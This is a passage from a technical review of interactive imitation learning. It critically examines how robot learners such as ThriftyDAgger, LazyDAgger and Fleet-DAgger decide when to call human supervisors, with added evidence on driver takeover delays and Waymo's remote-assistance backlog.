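$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.05$, the half-width grows by 0.045 after a miss and shrinks by 0.005 otherwise. Adding up the changes over $T$ steps gives

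$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \alpha + \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta T}$$

As long as the width stays bounded, the last term shrinks towards zero and the share of misses approaches 10%. This holds even if the expert or the road changes, so the method doesn't need exchangeability. But it controls only the long-run share, so misses can still cluster. If the half-width is 0.1 and the expert suddenly steers 0.5 away from the prediction, the interval needs nine corrections before it covers the expert's steering again.

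*Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) develops this approach for a learner that receives the expert's actions only some of the time. Its method, ConformalDAgger, asks the expert for help when the interval becomes too wide. In one test, a robot learned to wipe a whiteboard from an expert who wiped in a straight line. When the expert switched to a zigzag, ConformalDAgger asked for more help, up to about 35 time steps. It asked much less often when the expert kept wiping in a straight line.

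EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger did not detect the need for more feedback at the whiteboard. Their scores were based on earlier data, in which a straight line was correct. LazyDAgger, a variant of SafeDAgger, requested feedback at similar moments to ConformalDAgger but not in every episode, so it collected less data on the new pattern.

An online method can detect such a change only through the expert's actions. In the whiteboard test, a person occasionally stepped in without being asked, and those interventions could reveal the zigzag. If nobody steps in while the interval is narrow, a confident error goes uncorrected, as in SafeDAgger.

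## Trials with human supervisors and physical machines

In most of the experiments so far, the expert was a program that took over instantly and never got tired. Trials with people and physical machines are much smaller, but they can measure how often control passes between the person and the machine, how long the person takes to respond, and what happens when several robots need the same person.

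### A threshold from human takeovers

In HG-DAgger, a human driver decides when to take over, and the threshold $\tau$ is the average uncertainty score at the last quarter of those takeovers. The learner is an ensemble of networks that each output a steering angle and a speed. Kelly and colleagues call its uncertainty score *doubt* and compute it from the ensemble's variance in each output:

$$u = \sqrt{v_{\text{steering}}^2 + v_{\text{speed}}^2}$$

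Suppose the last quarter of the scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.13, so the threshold is their average, 0.06. A gate with this threshold would have left the learner in control at three of the four moments when the driver took over, because the scores at those moments were below 0.06. Unless all the scores are equal, at least one will always be below the average.

The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the trained learner in states below or above the threshold and let it drive without help.

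| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average time off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

The threshold clearly separated better starts from worse ones, but a collision every 1.6 kilometres is far from safe. The starting positions also spanned 12 metres sideways on a road 6 metres wide, so part of the gap may come from starts that were already off the road, which an ensemble should detect easily.

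For the road test, the researchers used a real car but simulated the obstacles. Each learner drove about a kilometre over five arrangements of obstacles. The HG-DAgger learner had no collisions or road departures, the DAgger learner had one of each, and the cloned learner had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too limited for firm conclusions. Even with no collisions in one kilometre, the true rate could still be up to about three per kilometre.

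They also used the threshold to map safe and dangerous positions for 40 random arrangements of obstacles. The threshold was close to the best possible value for telling free space from occupied space, but raising it by a fairly small factor marked dangerous areas as safe. Free space isn't always safe, because a car in a clear spot may already be unable to avoid a crash.

All these tests used the same kind of road with stationary cars, and the learner received exact distances instead of camera images. The tests don't show that the threshold would work in moving traffic. Kelly and colleagues left automatic handover for future work, so the road test didn't measure missed queries.

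### Separate thresholds for calling and releasing

A gate with a single threshold can switch back and forth when the score hovers around it. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the resulting burden on the expert as

$$B = L\,C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of handovers in either direction, $L$ is the time each one takes, and $D$ is the number of actions the expert performs. Time is in units of one action. Ten interventions of two actions each cost $20L + 20$, while two interventions of ten actions cost only $4L + 20$.

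LazyDAgger calls the expert the way SafeDAgger does, but it returns control to the learner only when the actual difference between their actions falls below a stricter threshold. It can measure this difference instead of predicting it because the expert is acting. During training, LazyDAgger also adds noise to the expert's actions so that the learner sees more recoveries.

LazyDAgger made 46% to 79% fewer handovers than SafeDAgger on three simulated walking and running robots. Hoque and colleagues then tested both methods on a physical robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it. They ran ten trials of each method, with a person helping when called.

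| Gate | Successes | Handovers | Expert actions | Failures in which the gate didn't call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 3 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 2 |

LazyDAgger needed nine more expert actions but 32 fewer handovers, so its total burden is lower whenever a handover takes more than $9/32 \approx 0.28$ times as long as an action.

The last column is a rare direct count of missed queries on a physical robot. Both of LazyDAgger's failures were missed queries. The second threshold improved what happened after a query, but it had no effect when the robot made none. Missed queries ended 5 of 20 trials across the two gates, which is consistent with a true rate between 9% and 49%.

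### Setting a budget for interventions

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that a learner can also need help in familiar states. For example, a ring wedged against the peg it should slide over may look familiar to the learner but still be hard to free. ThriftyDAgger therefore calls the expert if either a novelty score or a risk score is too high. The novelty score is the variance among the outputs of five networks. The risk score is $1 - Q$, where $Q$ estimates the chance that the learner will complete the task from its current state and action.

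A separate network learns $Q$ by temporal difference learning. Its target is 1 if the current state $s_t$ already meets the task's goal, and otherwise

$$\gamma\, Q\big(s_{t+1},\, \pi_{\text{learner}}(s_{t+1})\big)$$

with $\gamma = 0.9999$. Training data for this network include the learner's own attempts, which demonstrations alone don't provide.

The engineer chooses $\alpha$, the share of steps on which the robot should request help. ThriftyDAgger then sets the help threshold for each of its scores, novelty and risk, at the $1-\alpha$ quantile of that score across all states the learner has visited. With $\alpha = 1\%$, the novelty score caused handovers at a rate of 1.15% and the risk score at 0.79%. Each rate was close to $\alpha$, but together they came to almost 2%.

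The table shows results for threading a ring onto a peg in simulation, with a person giving help by keyboard.

| Method | Success alone | Success with help, after training | Success with help, during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 | 48 of 73 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 37 of 67 |
| HG-DAgger, person decides | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 83 of 83 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 76 of 86 |
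| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 72 of 81 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 62 of 80 |

Hoque and colleagues conclude from the 20 successes with help that the gate identifies the states that need it. But twenty trials can't rule out a failure rate of up to 14%, and ten training episodes failed even though a person was available, compared with none when a person decided when to intervene. Some of the ten failures may have happened because help arrived late or ended early, so they may not all be missed queries.

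On a physical surgical robot that routed a cable around four pegs, ThriftyDAgger's learner succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger's in 10 of 15. Both succeeded in all 15 with help.

A budget reflects how much help people can give, which may be much less than the robot needs. If 1% of the states a robot visits are dangerous and the score ranks them all at the top, a 1% budget covers all of them. If a snowstorm makes 20% of states dangerous, the same budget covers at most a twentieth of them. When ThriftyDAgger recalculates its thresholds, the high scores from the snow raise them, and the gate no longer calls for help in states where it would have before.

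An engineer could freeze the thresholds after training. The gate would then keep requesting help in the snow, but it would exceed its budget and might send more requests than the operators could answer. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are available, but the robots wouldn't need any less help then.

### Supervising three robots during a card game

The same researchers asked ten people to supervise three simulated ring-threading robots. A chime signaled when a robot needed help, and between calls the participants played a card-matching memory game. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead of playing. Each participant tried all four methods in random order, for about ten minutes each. The table shows averages per participant.

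| Method | Interventions | Rings threaded | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

Participants rated HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger as more demanding and frustrating than the other two methods. They found it hard to follow three robots at once, and they complained about SafeDAgger's repeated help requests in very similar states. This is some evidence that frequent requests annoy people and interrupt their other work. But SafeDAgger used a fixed threshold that marks about 20% of states as unsafe, while ThriftyDAgger had a target of 1%, so the comparison partly reflects the chosen settings.

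The study didn't count missed queries. Slow responses were also fairly harmless, because the simulator for this task pauses until the person presses a key, whereas a car on a motorway would keep moving.

### Sharing a few supervisors among many robots

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers $N$ robots that share $M$ supervisors. At each step, a priority score ranks the robots, and free supervisors go to those at the top. A robot that has already failed waits for someone to reset it, but an uncertain robot carries on alone if nobody is free, even if a gate has detected a problem.

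They judge each ranking by its *return on human effort*:

$$\frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{\text{tasks completed}}{1 + \text{human time spent helping}}$$

Their preferred ranking puts failed robots first, then uncertain robots, then those at risk of failing. Early in training, failed robots wait so that people can spend their time teaching. With 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors, this ranking achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. In a cube-turning task with robotic hands, it also led to more failures, perhaps because quick resets gave the hands more chances to drop the cube. The return measure does not penalize failures separately, which is reasonable for dropped cubes but would be unsuitable for cars.

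The simulated supervisors were trained programs. In a physical test, two people supervised four robot arms that pushed cubes, with three runs of 250 steps for each method. The preferred ranking performed only slightly better than the others. Hoque and colleagues suggest that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the learner can be very uncertain without needing help.

They also assume that supervisors switch between robots instantly and always understand the situation. Even under these assumptions, simultaneous requests are a problem. If each of 100 robots independently needs help 5% of the time, ten supervisors will be too few only about 1% of the time. But if a power cut makes 40 of the robots need help at once, 30 will be left without a supervisor.

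### Physical robots that queue for help

Yu, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *ARMADA*, built a system in which several physical robots work in parallel and put requests for help in a queue. The earliest request goes to the next free operator, even if a later one is more urgent. The learner is a diffusion policy, and its uncertainty score measures how far the run so far has strayed from the demonstrations:

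$$u = \min_n \sum_{i,j} \mu^n_{ij}\, c(o^n_i, o_j)$$

Here $c$ is the cost of matching moment $i$ of demonstration $n$ with moment $j$ of the run, based on the policy's embeddings. The weights $\mu^n_{ij}$ pair up the moments to minimize the total cost. The score is this total for the closest demonstration.

Yu and colleagues set the threshold using 30 runs, then tested it on 30 more, and did this in three rounds for each task. They published separate detection rates for two of the four tasks.

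| Task | Failures missed | False alarms on successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging a mug | 22% | 18% |
| Pouring marbles | 2% | 9% |

The paper's headline figure is an average balanced accuracy of nearly 95% across four tasks. On the mug task it was only 80%.

In these figures, a failure counts as caught if the warning comes at any point in the run, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can react late. After a warning, the robot can return to an earlier position while a person puts the objects back. This recovery is possible with spilled marbles in a laboratory, but not after a car crash.

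### Takeover delay on the road

A timely call also depends on how fast the person responds. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing the gap at 10 metres per second. If the car ahead keeps a constant speed, the driver must slow by at least

$$\frac{(\text{closing speed})^2}{2 \times \text{gap}}$$

to avoid a collision. That is 1.7 m/s² if braking starts immediately, 2.5 m/s² after a one-second delay, and 5 m/s² after two seconds, which is hard braking.

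In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) recorded 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. These systems control steering and speed but require the driver to watch the road, and they aren't necessarily imitation learners. In 2,031 of the cases analysed, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum *time to collision* (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. The median time until the danger had passed was about 2.1 seconds.

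These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and in about two thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, they acted before the assistance switched off. People doing something else may take much longer. Wang and Zhou cite work by Eriksson and Stanton in which takeovers without urgency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 771 metres in 25.7 seconds.

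Wang and Zhou also tried to predict takeovers. They fitted a model of how drivers brake after taking over, then compared the assisted car's approach over the previous second with the model's prediction. A takeover was more likely soon after the car approached faster than the model predicted. But adding this comparison to other measurements of the approach raised the AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.765, in a sample of 1,887 approaches and 308 takeovers.

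Some hazards may not appear in the system's data. The researchers reviewed 323 safety-critical cases of rapid closing, and in 97 of them the car ahead was visible on video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded signals. A gate that relied on those signals could miss the danger. The dataset can't show how often queries are missed, because it includes only takeovers that happened.

### When many cars ask at once

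Waymo's driverless taxis can request advice from remote staff when their software has low confidence about what to do. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the lights were out, but so many requested confirmation at once that replies were delayed, and the delays added to the congestion.

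Waymo told a city hearing that about 70 people are on duty at any time to help its fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. The fleet has more than 2,500 cars, so there is roughly one person for every 36 cars. There were 63 reports of taxis stopped at junctions. Staff shortages may not explain all of them, because the cars also lost their mobile connection.

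During the outage, these taxis asked for help more often than people could answer. Any gate that depends on a shared group of supervisors could have the same problem, so it matters little here whether Waymo's driving policy learned by imitation. The reported figures don't show how often a car should have asked for help and didn't.

### Mistakes and attention

The person who answers a robot's request for help can also make mistakes. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), a human operator succeeded only about 40% of the time on a precise insertion task at the default control setting. Smaller, slower movements made the operator more accurate. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), an operator dealt with a robot's failures but made it collide with another robot while returning it to its starting position. *Waymo*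 (Blasting News, 2026) reports that a remote worker told a taxi to pass a school bus whose warning lights were flashing.

If a gate misses a share $m$ of the learner's errors and the expert prevents a share $r$ of the rest, the share that still leads to failure is

$$m + (1-m)(1-r)$$

With $m = 5\%$ and $r = 90\%$, this is 14.5%, nearly three times the gate's miss rate. A slow response lowers $r$ just as a wrong action does.

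A supervisor who rarely hears from the robot may also stop paying attention. The card-game study can't test this, because participants received several calls within ten minutes. With a better learner, people would wait hours between calls, and they might have little recent practice at taking over when a call came.
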